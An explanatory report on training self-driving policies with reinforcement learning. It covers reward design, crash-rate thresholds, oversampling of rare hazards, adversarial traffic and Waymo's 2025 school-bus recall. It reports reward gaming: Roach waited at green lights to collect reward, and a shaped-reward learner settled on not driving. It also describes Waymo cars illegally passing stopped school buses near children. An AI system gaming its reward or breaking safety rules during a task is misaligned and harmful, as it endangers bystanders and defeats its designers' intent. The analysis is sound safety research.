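Waymo's 2022 experiment tested the mildest degree of novelty, rare cases that were also present in training. Its hardest test scenes came from the same city and fleet as the training scenes, and 40,000 comparably difficult scenes were available for training. The move from Singapore to Boston was a new combination of familiar elements, because the training data included cars, pedestrians and intersections but not Boston's street layout or its side of the road for driving. Waymo's long-tail benchmark falls between these two. Some of its cities appear only in the test, but its 11 scene types also appear in training. None of these tests isolated a new kind of event, so they don't show whether a collision penalty would help a car in a situation that no recording or simulator contained.

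## Learning to drive from reward alone

In Waymo's experiment, only the imitation term kept the car moving, because the reward consisted entirely of penalties. Researchers have since trained driving policies without human demonstrations by adding a reward for making progress and simulating far more driving. *DriveZero* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, from the carmaker Xiaomi. A teacher policy first learns by RL in a simulator that gives it the exact position of everything nearby. A second policy, which gets only camera images, then learns to copy the teacher.

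### Turning recorded drives into interactive worlds

He and colleagues took the simulated worlds from 922,703 scenes in nuPlan, a public collection of recorded drives that is also a benchmark. Each world starts with the recorded positions and speeds of the car and everyone around it, and the policy drives the car from then on. The policy receives a list of up to 96 road users, the nearby lanes and the state of the traffic lights, but no images.

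In half of the worlds, the other vehicles replay their recorded movements. In the other half they follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a vehicle's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead, so they brake if the policy pulls in front of them. Pedestrians always replay the recording.

If the car has left its recorded path, someone who appears partway through the recording could land on top of it. The simulator therefore adds newcomers only while the car is within 5 meters of its recorded position and within about 20 degrees of its recorded direction. This rule can keep dangers out of the simulation, such as a child stepping out from behind an SUV. A car that slows down earlier than the human driver did can fall more than 5 meters behind, and the child may never appear. The policy then gets no practice at meeting the child at a safe speed.

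Sudden braking by the vehicle ahead is rare in the recordings, so the Xiaomi team added it by hand, combining this oversampling with a reward. Each vehicle in the car's path has a 3 percent chance of being selected at the start. Five times a second, a selected vehicle has a 5 percent chance of braking hard to a stop, so it brakes after about four seconds on average.

The teacher starts from random settings and trains with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard RL method. In each round, it drives for 110 steps, or 22 seconds, in 196,608 worlds at once, and PPO then uses the rewards to update its policy. The 2,400 rounds took about 21 hours on 96 graphics chips and gave the teacher up to 330 years of simulated driving.

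### The teacher's reward

The reward at each step is

*r* = *h* + *g* + (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*₆) / 110.

The term *h* is −1 for a collision and about −2, depending on speed, for leaving the road. Either event ends the drive and sets the other terms to zero. The term *g* is a single bonus of 0.5 for coming within 1.5 meters of a goal point. The six *q* terms are scores between 0 and 1 for keeping to one lane, staying near its center, keeping clear of the curb, comfort, time to a possible collision, and speed. These scores are multiplied, so high scores can't make up for a low one. If five are perfect and the sixth is 0.1, the step earns a tenth of the maximum. A perfect drive earns 1 point from these scores and 0.5 from the goal.

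Human driving still influences the training. The goal point is a place the recorded driver later reached, although half of the time the simulator may move it to a nearby lane center. The policy therefore gets a hint about where a competent driver went, but not about how to get there. Most of the situations it trains on are ones recorded drivers got into, apart from those its own mistakes create.

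### Results against replayed human drives

The nuPlan benchmark runs a planner through 15-second scenarios and scores each one from 0 to 100 for progress, safety, compliance and comfort. The table compares the teacher with the recorded human drives and with Diffusion Planner, a policy trained by imitation.

| Scenarios | Other vehicles | Replayed human | Diffusion Planner | Xiaomi's teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
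| General (1,118) | Replayed | 93.53 | 89.87 | 95.16 |
| General (1,118) | Reactive | 80.32 | 82.80 | 94.25 |
| Random (261) | Replayed | 94.03 | 89.19 | 94.50 |
| Random (261) | Reactive | 75.86 | 82.93 | 95.00 |
| Hard (272) | Replayed | 85.96 | 75.99 | 89.97 |
| Hard (272) | Reactive | 68.80 | 69.22 | 89.18 |

The teacher's 20-point lead on the hard reactive scenarios is weak evidence that it drives better than humans, because in reactive mode the other vehicles depart from the recording and the recorded human can't respond to them. The comparison is fairer when the other vehicles also follow their recorded paths, and the teacher then leads by 1.6, 0.5 and 4.0 points. Even those margins may overstate its advantage. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) found that the standard nuPlan software for turning a recorded path into steering and acceleration lowers the human's score.

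The comparison with imitation is more informative. With replayed traffic, Diffusion Planner scored 14 points lower on the hard scenarios than on the general ones, while the teacher scored only 5 points lower. But the hard set contains just 68 minutes of driving. The teacher's collision scores there correspond to about 3 at-fault collisions in 272 scenarios with replayed traffic and about 7 with reactive traffic. A test this small can show which planner copes better with difficult traffic, but not how either would handle a one-in-a-million event.

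### A camera planner that copies the teacher

The second policy, the camera planner, has to work from images. Each moment in the recordings includes camera images and the positions of everything nearby, so the teacher can plan from the positions while the camera planner learns from the images. For each of about 100,000 scenes, the teacher drives four seconds ahead, and its path becomes the demonstration. The camera planner proposes 64 paths, and training moves only the closest one toward the teacher's, so different proposals can specialize in different maneuvers. Another part of the network learns to rate the proposals, and the planner follows the highest-rated one.

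This final stage is open-loop imitation learning with a machine as the demonstrator. He and colleagues tested the effect of changing the demonstrator on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores short plans. A small version of the planner scored 93.92 when it copied human paths and 93.61 when it copied the teacher's. The teacher-trained version scored higher than the human-trained one, at 94.41, only when the researchers also had the teacher drive to other destinations from the same starting point. RL therefore helped at this stage because it could supply demonstrations that no human had recorded.

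The full-size planner scored 94.8 on NAVSIM, the same as the human drivers, and 95.3 with another 237,000 simulated scenes. Its rating network had trained on the components of the NAVSIM score, a considerable advantage on that test. The planner did much worse on HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator with realistic images, for which it had no special training. It scored 46.6, above the previous best of 38.5, but completed only 54.5 percent of the route on average. Xiaomi has also driven a small fleet of real cars with a version of the teacher that gets its information from the car's own detection software. The team reports a demonstration on a crowded city road, but no accident or intervention rates.

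### Self-play: learning from copies of oneself

Xiaomi's training worlds begin with recorded traffic, but Apple researchers had already shown that a policy could learn without it. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) put copies of one policy in control of every vehicle in a simulator called Gigaflow. As the policy improves, the traffic around it improves too, and interactions between the copies produce situations that nobody had to script. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) presents this as the method's main appeal, since many dangerous interactions that arise in self-play almost never occur in human recordings.

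The Gigaflow policy trained on 1.6 billion kilometers of simulated driving, at a rate of 42 years of experience per hour on a single machine with eight graphics chips. It beat the previous best results on three benchmarks, including scenes with recorded human traffic, without any human data in training. In simulation among copies of itself, it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents, but real drivers behave differently. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained only to maximize reward may be unpredictable to humans and unable to coordinate with them safely. Researchers preparing for road use in the Estonian city of Tartu tried to reproduce Gigaflow's results with public software, but *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports that their policies fell short.

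A few demonstrations can help when simulated experience is limited. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a policy trained by self-play on 100 maps caused a collision in 28.9 percent of tests with IDM traffic. Adding 30 minutes of human driving data cut the rate to 16.8 percent. Training on 10,000 maps without human data cut it to 3.2 percent.

### Simple and heavily shaped rewards

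Jaeger and colleagues asked how much guidance a driving reward should contain. Many earlier rewards added up separate terms for matching the speed, position and heading set by a rule-based planner. Roach, a system trained with such a reward, sometimes learned to wait at green lights. It received the full reward for standing still at a red light, and lights in the simulator were red most of the time, so waiting for the next red was easier than driving on.

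CaRL rewards the car only for progress. At each step, the reward is the percentage of the route the car has just covered, multiplied by factors between 0 and 1 that reduce it for lesser faults such as speeding. A collision subtracts 1 point and ends the drive, so the car also loses any reward it could have received on the rest of the route.

The comparison took place in CARLA, a driving simulator with staged hazards. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each infraction. With 256 driving samples per policy update, PPO scored 34 using the shaped Roach reward and 21 using the simple one. With 1,024 samples per update, it scored 2 using the shaped reward and 38 using the simple one. Jaeger and colleagues explain that the learner with the shaped reward got stuck in a policy of not driving, which earned reward for good position and heading. Larger batches matter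 because they let many simulators run in parallel. With 300 million samples in total, PPO scored 64 using the simple reward.

A policy that imitated a rule-based driver was not far behind, with a score of 62. The rule-based driver scored 73, but it had an unfair advantage because it received information from the simulator about which hazard was coming. On nuPlan's general scenarios, CaRL scored 91.3 with replayed traffic and 90.6 with reactive traffic. Changing the reward to match the benchmark's formula and doubling the training data raised these scores to 93.9 and 93.1, but the researchers advise against that reward in general because it made driving worse in CARLA.

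### The crash rate at which driving and staying put score the same

High benchmark scores don't show whether a reward penalizes crashes sensibly. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) devised a test that needs no training. It compares the total reward for three trips, one that succeeds, one that goes well until a crash halfway, and one in which the car stays parked. Any sensible reward should give the successful trip the highest total and the crash the lowest. Of the nine published rewards they could test this way, seven gave the crash a higher total than staying parked.

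If the ranking is right, the next step is to find the success rate *p* at which driving and staying put have the same average score:

*G*(stay) = *p* × *G*(success) + (1 − *p*) × *G*(crash),

where *G* is the total reward for a trip. At any success rate above *p*, the reward favors driving.

One of their examples is a policy for crossing intersections. It gets −0.01 for every 0.2-second step, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. A successful crossing takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps, and earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A crash halfway earns −0.1 − 10 = −10.1. Waiting until the 20-second time limit takes 100 steps and earns −1. This gives

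*p* = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835.

The reward therefore favors crossing even if almost one attempt in six ends in a crash. Each crossing is about 20 meters long, so that is a crash every 110 meters. The reward favors crossing at the highest crash rates when parked vehicles or buildings block the view, which is when a careful driver would wait longest. The time limit is then 60 seconds, and a car that waits it out loses 3 points. If the other figures stay the same, *p* falls to 0.65, and the reward favors crossing even if one attempt in three ends in a crash.

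All nine rewards would accept more frequent crashes than Knox and colleagues estimated for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers. That estimate is roughly one crash per 2,000 kilometers, and the strictest reward would accept about 2,000 times as many. For the intersection reward to require driving as safe as the teenagers', its collision penalty would have to be about −180,000 instead of −10. With penalties that large, averages again take a huge number of trials to measure, and a learner that still crashes often may end up never moving. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty gradually to its true value as the policy improves.

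The same calculation works for the two newer rewards. It ignores discounting and assumes that a stationary car gets full marks on Xiaomi's six quality scores.

| Reward | Success | Crash halfway | Staying put | Driving scores higher if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection crossing | 0.8 | −10.1 | −1 | fewer than 1 trip in 6 ends in a crash |
| CaRL, in CARLA | 100 | 49 | 0 | always |
| Xiaomi's teacher | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 | fewer than 1 trip in 4 ends in a crash |

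Both trained policies crash far less often than these thresholds would allow. Avoiding a crash always increases the total reward, so training favors better driving wherever it can prevent one. CaRL's reward fails even the basic ranking, yet its policy hit fewer pedestrians than any other learned planner in the comparison. The threshold matters when better driving can't remove the risk, such as in thick fog or at a blind corner. The right decision there may be not to go, but neither reward would train a policy to make that decision.

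### Does a reward generalize because it states the goal?

CaRL is designed partly on the principle that a reward should specify what to do, not how to do it. This suggests an argument that RL should cope better than imitation with unfamiliar dangers. A collision penalty applies equally to hitting a branch, a sofa or a horse, while a demonstration of steering around a fallen branch covers only branches.

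A trained policy normally does not use the reward on the road. It is a fixed network, and the penalty affected it only through the collisions and near misses in training. If the simulator contained no horses, the policy was never penalized for hitting one. The policy may still avoid a horse because it resembles other obstacles, but a policy trained to imitate human drivers could generalize in that way too.

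The reward also has to include a penalty for each harm the policy should avoid. Xiaomi's teacher receives no penalty for running a red light. In a separate experiment, a policy was given the state of the lights but no penalty for running them. It ran red lights in 3.88 percent of the scenes in which the human driver had obeyed them. Adding a red-light penalty to the reward reduced this to 2.03 percent. Because nuPlan does not penalize running a red light, the change also lowered all six nuPlan scores, by 1.2 to 3.1 points, and choosing by score would favor the policy that ran more red lights.

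Producing the dangerous events takes a lot of manual work. Jaeger and colleagues wrote a program that places staged hazards about every 100 meters along the training routes. They note that self-play can't generate construction sites, opening car doors or emergency vehicles, because these don't arise from cars driving among one another. A person has to think of such events in advance, as when writing rules by hand.

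A policy can also use the reward while driving. In one version of Xiaomi's teacher, the software samples up to 64 possible actions, simulates each for one second, and switches to the best if its predicted total reward is clearly higher. This applies the stated goal directly to the current situation, even if it is unfamiliar. The method raised the average nuPlan score from 93.0 to 93.6, and the score on the hard scenarios with replayed traffic from 90.0 to 91.1, but made no difference on the hard scenarios with reactive traffic. The simulation keeps other road users turning and accelerating at their current rates, so it can't account for a child who is still hidden.

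Most of these tests covered rare or difficult cases of kinds that were present in training. CaRL was trained and tested on the same seven types of hazard in the same simulated towns, and the nuPlan test scenarios come from the same collection of drives as Xiaomi's training worlds. Gigaflow's tests among recorded human drivers and the camera planner's HUGSIM test combined familiar elements in new ways, but none of the tests examined a new kind of event on its own.

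## Training more often on dangerous road scenes

Some of the simulators in the last section staged dangers on purpose. CaRL's simulator placed a hazard about every 100 meters, and Xiaomi's made vehicles brake without warning. This oversampling has much the same effect as a larger penalty, with less noise.

### Why oversampling resembles a larger penalty

Let *p*(*x*) be the share of real driving that consists of scene *x*, and *q*(*x*) its share of the training data. Let *L*(*x*) be the learner's loss in that scene, meaning its error or its negative reward. The average loss in training is

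Σ *q*(*x*) *L*(*x*) = Σ *p*(*x*) · [*q*(*x*) / *p*(*x*)] · *L*(*x*).

The right-hand side is an average over natural driving, with each scene's loss multiplied by *q*/*p*. Showing a hazard 100 times as often therefore has the same expected effect as multiplying its loss by 100.

Showing hazards more often makes training less noisy than increasing their loss. Suppose one scene in 1,000 contains a hazard and each training update uses 1,000 scenes. At that rate, 37 percent of updates include no hazard, so a larger loss has no effect on them. The others usually include one or two hazards, each with 100 times its usual influence on the policy. If one scene in ten contains a hazard instead, nearly every update includes between 80 and 120 of them. The random spread in their total influence falls from about 100 percent of the average to about 10 percent. The variance formula of Shalev-Shwartz and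 colleagues gives a similar result for accident penalties. Multiplying the penalty by *k* multiplies the variance by *k*², while multiplying the accident's frequency by *k* multiplies the variance only by about *k*.

Oversampling helps more if the extra examples differ from one another. Replaying the same forty recordings reduces the noise but adds no new children or streets, whereas a simulator can vary the child's speed and the van's position.

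For policies that learn from reward, oversampling a scene is only partly like raising the penalty, because it repeats the scene's gains along with its penalties. If the child is already in view, the best action stays the same and the learner gets more practice at it. If the child is still hidden, the policy can't tell a street with a child from one without, and oversampling changes how often a risky action ends badly. In the earlier example of the double-parked car, a penalty of 5,000 points left the average score for passing at full speed at +0.5. If a simulator sends out a child once in 100 passes instead of once in 10,000, the average becomes 1 − 5,000/100 = −49, the same as raising the penalty to 500,000 at the original rate. The policy then learns to slow down for every double-parked car.

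### Undoing the distortion with importance weights

An engineer can cancel this effect by multiplying each scene's loss by its importance weight, *p*/*q*. Each simulated scene with a child then counts one hundredth as much, and the average returns to +0.5. The learner has still practiced on many more scenes with children, so the estimate is less noisy than it would be at the natural rate.

Measuring a car's safety requires the weights, because the raw crash rate describes only the staged traffic. In training, whether to use them depends on whether the original loss already reflects the harm. If the penalty matches the true harm of an injury, leaving out the weights exaggerates that harm and makes the car too cautious. Behavioral cloning counts all mistakes equally, however harmful they are. Leaving out the weights corrects this flaw, so an engineer would normally do so and accept some extra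 caution.

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) relied on these weights to test self-driving cars in simulation. It trained the vehicles around a self-driving car to attack it. These vehicles drive naturally most of the time, but at selected moments one of them makes a dangerous maneuver with a learned probability. On a two-lane highway, this raised the crash rate from 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.21 × 10⁻³ per 400-meter run, about 20,000 times the natural rate, so each crash was weighted on average as about one twenty-thousandth of a crash. The weighted crash rates matched those from natural traffic within the experiment's precision. The method needed 91,000 runs to reach the same precision that took 190 million runs in natural traffic.

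The attackers also had to learn from rare events. When Feng and colleagues trained them with ordinary RL to cause as many crashes as possible, learning stalled from the start. It succeeded after they discarded the 99.3 percent of steps with no realistic chance of a crash.

Importance weights depend on knowing *p*, which here came from a model of natural traffic. They also can't account for events the simulator never produces. If *q* is zero for an aircraft landing on the road, the average will leave that event out.

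The Michigan group behind this work has since used the idea to train the driving policy itself. According to University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026), near misses are a thousand times as common as crashes in simulated testing, and training on both improved a vehicle's safety performance by 90 percent at the university's test track. The announcement gives no crash counts. Henry Liu, who directs the track, describes a "seesaw problem" with targeted training, in which engineers fix one weakness and later find another side of it or a new one.

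### Which recorded moments count as critical

A team that has only recordings must first find the moments worth repeating. Guillen-Perez (2025), in *Mining the Long Tail*, compared three ways of scoring them, using more than 100,000 scenes from Waymo's public driving data:

- Hand-chosen signs of danger, such as sudden braking, another vehicle on a converging path, or a road edge close by.
- Disagreement between models. Five small imitation policies each train on a different 80 percent of the data, and a moment scores high if they predict very different steering and acceleration.
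- Rarity of the human driver's action. Emergency braking scores high and driving straight ahead scores low.

Each score had two versions, one applied to single moments and one to whole scenes, for a total of six. All six used the same form of offline RL, which estimates the value of actions from recordings alone and deliberately assigns low values to actions that the recordings don't contain. Higher-scoring data came up more often in training, but no data was discarded. In the Waymo experiment, by contrast, training on only the hardest 1% of scenes made cloning worse. The table shows results, in percent, from closed-loop simulation on held-out scenes.

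| How training data came up | Collisions | Left the road | Ran a red light | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 16.0 | 29.5 | 15.0 | 63.5 |
| Evenly, with a cloning term | 14.0 | 24.0 | 13.5 | 64.5 |
| Signs of danger, by moment | 8.0 | 20.5 | 3.5 | 74.5 |
| Signs of danger, by scene | 11.5 | 25.5 | 5.0 | 72.0 |
| Model disagreement, by moment | 5.5 | 15.0 | 2.5 | 81.0 |
| Model disagreement, by scene | 8.5 | 22.0 | 3.0 | 75.0 |
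| Rare actions, by moment | 6.5 | 16.5 | 4.0 | 79.5 |
| Rare actions, by scene | 9.0 | 17.0 | 5.0 | 78.5 |

Guillen-Perez emphasizes the drop in collisions from 16.0 to 5.5 percent. The second row is probably the fairer baseline, because the paper describes a temporary cloning term in every learner's training. Compared with that row, collisions still fell by 61 percent. The cars show no sign of excess caution, since they also reached their goals more often and braked less abruptly.

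The gap between model disagreement and rare actions is ten collisions in the stated 1,000 test scenes, which is too small to rank the two methods. Guillen-Perez also concludes that scoring single moments improves reactions while scoring whole scenes improves longer-term planning. The first claim fits the table, but the second is doubtful because scoring single moments led to more cars reaching their goals with all three methods.

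These policies are still far from roadworthy, since the best of them left the road in 15 percent of scenes. The training and test scenes also came from the same collection. Model disagreement can be used to find unusual moments that nobody thought to look for, but only if a car recorded them.

### A pedestrian hidden by a truck

A learner that meets the same danger in every run should master it if rarity is the whole problem. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried something close to this in the CARLA simulator in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*. In their scenario, a pedestrian steps into the car's path from in front of a large truck stopped at the roadside. The policy receives the distance to the nearest object in each of 36 directions, the car's speed and the position of the car's goal. Twice a second, it chooses whether to brake, hold speed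 or accelerate, and whether to steer left, right or straight ahead.

The reward is −10 for a collision and +5 for reaching the goal, with small terms for speed and steering. An ordinary RL learner collided in its first encounters and still collided after extended training. Its reward stopped improving and fluctuated widely. Hu and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure was not enough to produce consistently safe behavior.

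The reward may be part of the cause. Ignoring its small terms, continuing to drive scores higher than never moving as long as fewer than one trip in three ends in a collision. But avoiding the pedestrian would have scored even higher, and the learner did not reliably learn to do that.

Hu and colleagues' own system briefly hands control to an expert policy when a signal called fear passes a threshold. A group of networks predicts what will happen over the next few steps, and the signal combines the predicted danger with the networks' uncertainty. The threshold drops when recent predictions have been poor, so the expert takes over sooner in unfamiliar situations. In the truck scene, the expert had learned from human driving and from corrections that people made while it drove.

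The learner then imitates the expert's actions, giving more weight to those it estimates were better than its own. Fear also acts as a penalty on actions during RL, much as in the intrinsic fear method of Lipton and colleagues. Trained this way, the policy started out cautious, then sped up while keeping a larger margin before a possible collision.

The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the expert's guidance from that of the fear penalty, and the results are training curves, not crash rates on a separate test. A trial with a small wheeled robot, which made 20 runs on each of four indoor obstacle courses, better indicates which part mattered. Imitation from fixed recordings succeeded in 33 of the 80 runs, a standard RL method in 47, imitation with human corrections during driving in 70, and the full system in all 80. Imitation with corrections therefore achieved most of the full system's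 improvement over RL, which fits the theory that an imitator needs guidance in the states its own actions lead to.

But the robot had practiced in a replica of the same courses, and the description of the truck experiment mentions no test with a different vehicle, street or pedestrian. A policy could do well in that experiment by learning to slow down near that one truck.

### Traffic that learns to attack

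Repeating one scene is the narrowest form of oversampling. At the other extreme, a second learner can keep generating new scenes that the current policy handles badly. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) describes such a system, ADV-0, which starts from recorded traffic and changes the path of one other vehicle.

For each scene, a traffic model proposes 32 paths for that vehicle. The system estimates the total reward *J* that the car would earn against each path, by comparing the path with the car's last five drives through the scene. It then picks path *k* with a probability proportional to

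exp(−*J*ₖ / τ).

Paths that would reduce the car's reward more are therefore more likely to be chosen. The attacker can look for any failure that the reward covers, including collisions, forcing the car off the road, and leaving it stuck. τ controls how strongly the choice favors the worst paths. Near zero, the system always picks the worst path, which overwhelmed the policy before it had learned to handle attacks. At 5, the choice was so random that the attacks rarely exposed a weakness. A value of 0.1 worked best.

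The traffic model also trains from time to time, using pairs of paths it has generated. This training makes the more damaging path in each pair more likely, while a term in the training objective keeps the model close to realistic traffic. As the car improves, the attacks shift to situations it still can't handle.

The researchers trained policies on 400 scenes with six RL algorithms and tested them on 100 other scenes. They also trained policies on unmodified recordings and against two earlier kinds of attacker, a fixed heuristic and CAT, which aims for collisions. The table gives average crash rates in percent.

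| Trained against | Replayed traffic | Heuristic attacks | CAT attacks | ADV-0 attacks | SAGE attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed traffic | 20.9 | 31.0 | 36.8 | 37.4 | 33.9 |
| Heuristic attacks | 20.1 | 27.9 | 31.1 | 33.1 | 31.2 |
| CAT attacks | 18.3 | 26.1 | 31.3 | 33.2 | 30.7 |
| ADV-0 attacks | 15.9 | 21.7 | 27.1 | 28.9 | 26.3 |

The last column is the most informative, because none of the policies trained against SAGE, another attack generator. ADV-0 training reduced the crash rate against SAGE from 33.9 to 26.3 percent, a relative fall of 22 percent. The crash rate against ADV-0's own attacks fell by almost the same proportion, 23 percent, so the policies had not simply learned to handle attacks from one generator. They also completed more of their routes than the policies trained on replayed traffic, so they weren't avoiding crashes just by driving less.

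Hu and colleagues' system did even better when the surrounding traffic attacked it, colliding in 13.2 percent of 100 held-out scenes, compared with 43.8 percent for standard RL. But the same method generated the attacks for training and testing, so only the underlying recordings were new in the test.

The researchers also tested ADV-0 on real events instead of generated attacks, using 500 more scenes from Waymo's recordings that contained near-collisions, hard braking or unusual movements. When other traffic reacted to the car, policies trained on replays had a near miss in 90 percent of runs, compared with 63 percent for policies trained with ADV-0. This is better evidence that the training carries over to real events, although the test scenes came from the same dataset as the training scenes.

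*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* also proves a lower limit on how well a policy will do in real traffic. The limit is the policy's performance under attack minus a term that grows with the difference between the attacker's traffic and ordinary traffic. With a typical discount factor of 0.99, that term is about 140 times the product of the highest achievable value and the square root of the difference, so the guarantee is very weak unless the attacks are almost indistinguishable from ordinary traffic. The proof also assumes that real traffic stays close to what is normal in the traffic model, which may not be true of the dangers that matter most here.

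Training on harder scenes doesn't always make a policy more careful, either. *Lamarck's Driving School* (2026) compares the results of training the same initial policy on different mixes of scenes. The mix with the densest traffic and smallest safety margins produced a policy that accepted a narrow gap and crashed. The mix with the fewest vehicles produced one that avoided the conflict but then swerved off the road. These are single examples, and the paper doesn't attribute the outcomes to any one feature of the mixes.

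### Hazards that no car has recorded

ADV-0 can make a recorded vehicle cut in or brake, but it can't add an elephant to the scene. Simulators now do this with world models, which generate what the car's sensors would pick up. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a repeating cycle. The driving policy chooses the car's steering, throttle and brake. A simulator updates the positions of the car and everything around it, and the world model turns these into the next camera images. The policy then responds to those images.

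Waymo's version starts from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that learned from a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo (2026) explains that further training taught the model to produce matching readings for lidar, the laser sensor that measures distance. Engineers can change a scene by describing it in words, by moving road users and lanes, or by having the car drive a different route. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, a lion, and a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur. Waymo's fleet had never observed some of these situations, so the model must have learned what they look like from the videos.

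Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes simulated traffic that responds when the car swerves or brakes, unlike the replays in the company's 2022 experiment. A separate AI system, the Critic, looks for bad driving in tens of billions of simulated miles and on real roads.

Neither account reports how much training in generated scenes improves driving. A simulated elephant may look real but move unrealistically, and a policy could learn to rely on that error. Someone also has to think of a hazard before requesting a scene that contains it. For a known hazard, engineers can record the real object instead, as Waymo did with parked school buses.

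Guillen-Perez's test covered rare cases that were present in training, and the truck experiment repeated a single case. ADV-0's tests against SAGE and on the 500 recorded scenes went somewhat further by including new combinations of familiar vehicles and maneuvers. Waymo's generated animals could be used to test a new kind of event, but only if engineers kept all such animals out of training and checked the result against something other than the world model that generated them.

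## Stopped school buses: Waymo's recall and the violations after it

In December 2025, Waymo tested its cars using parked school buses because the cars kept driving past buses that were letting children on or off. A bus that stops for children flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. Blad (2026) explains in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that every US state requires drivers in both directions to stop for it on a two-lane road without a median, though laws differ on wider roads. The danger is well known and the correct response is simple, but Waymo's cars continued to break the law after a software update meant to stop them from doing so.

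### The first incidents

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street on the bus's right. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then steered right to clear the front corner of the bus, left across its front, and left again along its whole left side. It passed close to students getting off, then passed the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17. Because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

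Waymo said that its car was leaving a driveway that the bus was blocking, that the bus's lights and stop sign were not visible, and that the car kept a safe distance from the children, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*.

The Atlanta incident prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to review footage from its bus cameras. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that no bus driver had alerted the district. The cameras had recorded the first illegal pass by a Waymo car in the first week of school in August, and the total reached 12 by late October and 19 by November 20.

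In the videos that NewsNation describes, some cars did not stop at all. Others drove past the first of the bus's two stop arms, halted abruptly beside the bus, and then passed the second. Others waited a few seconds and then drove around the bus. On November 14, a car stopped while a student crossed in front of it, then accelerated before the student had left the road. The district's transportation director, Kris Hafezizadeh, said that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*).

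### Why a car that had stopped drove on

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's official explanation. Waymo had designed its software to avoid blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. While a car was waiting for a school bus, the software could determine that the car might be blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and move the car to clear the way. In some cases, this led the car to pass a school bus illegally.

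Both aims are sensible, and in most traffic they don't conflict. The feature had been in the software for some time without causing this behavior. The behavior began with a release dated August 20, 2025, which changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. This change made the software classify the car as being in the way more often.

A change in prediction can have this effect. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a planner assigns a penalty of 8 points to passing the bus and 10 points to blocking a priority vehicle, multiplied by the estimated probability that the car is blocking one. At a probability of 0.1, the penalty for waiting is 1 point, so the car waits. If a new prediction method raises the estimate to 0.9, the penalty for waiting becomes 9 points and the car drives on, although nobody has changed the planner's point values. Raising the penalty for passing above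 10 would solve this conflict, but a real planner balances many aims, and several small penalties for waiting could still add up to more than the penalty for passing. A strict ranking, in which no amount of obstruction can justify passing the bus, removes the need to find a large enough penalty.

The recall report similarly describes the remedy as software that does not prioritize clearing the way for other vehicles over staying still for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. To produce this intended result, Waymo may have changed a penalty, added a rule, retrained a network, or combined these approaches.

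Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025, a month before the release, so the new behavior could not have appeared in those miles.

The conflict with priority vehicles can't explain every violation. Waymo linked the conflict to 12 citations between September 25 and November 14, and the first event the company knew of was on September 22. Austin's cameras recorded illegal passes in August, but the August release did not reach most of the fleet until mid-September. Waymo's description of the conflict also fits the cars that never stopped less well than those that stopped and then drove on. The update included other, unspecified improvements around school buses, which suggests Waymo knew of more than one weakness.

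### The update and the recall

Waymo's engineers identified the conflict in October. On October 30, a company safety committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release, and Waymo installed it across the fleet between November 5 and 17.

On November 5, Waymo wrote to the Austin school district that software updates were in place. In its November 20 reply, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the district counted five violations since Waymo's letter and demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Those five violations are weak evidence against the finished update because the latest was on November 14, when some cars may still have had the old software.

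Stronger evidence came on December 1, two weeks after every car had the update, when a Waymo car passed an Austin bus while students were boarding. The bus had been standing with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, the district's police chief told FOX Business (*US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*).

NHTSA had meanwhile asked Waymo whether it had suspended service at those hours and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo announced a recall on December 5 but said that its existing fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*). The December 10 recall filing covered 3,067 vehicles but required no further work on them because they were already running the new software.

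### Two cars and seven buses in a parking lot

In early December, Hafezizadeh offered Waymo the district's buses and a parking lot for testing. Waymo brought two cars, and the district provided seven buses from different manufacturers. According to Ekbatani, the tests lasted four hours and the district's staff did everything Waymo asked. "The unfortunate part is, after that, they had another two or three violations," Hafezizadeh said. One was probably the December 19 incident that Blad describes, in which a Waymo car drove through the opposing lane as a child was preparing to cross to a waiting bus.

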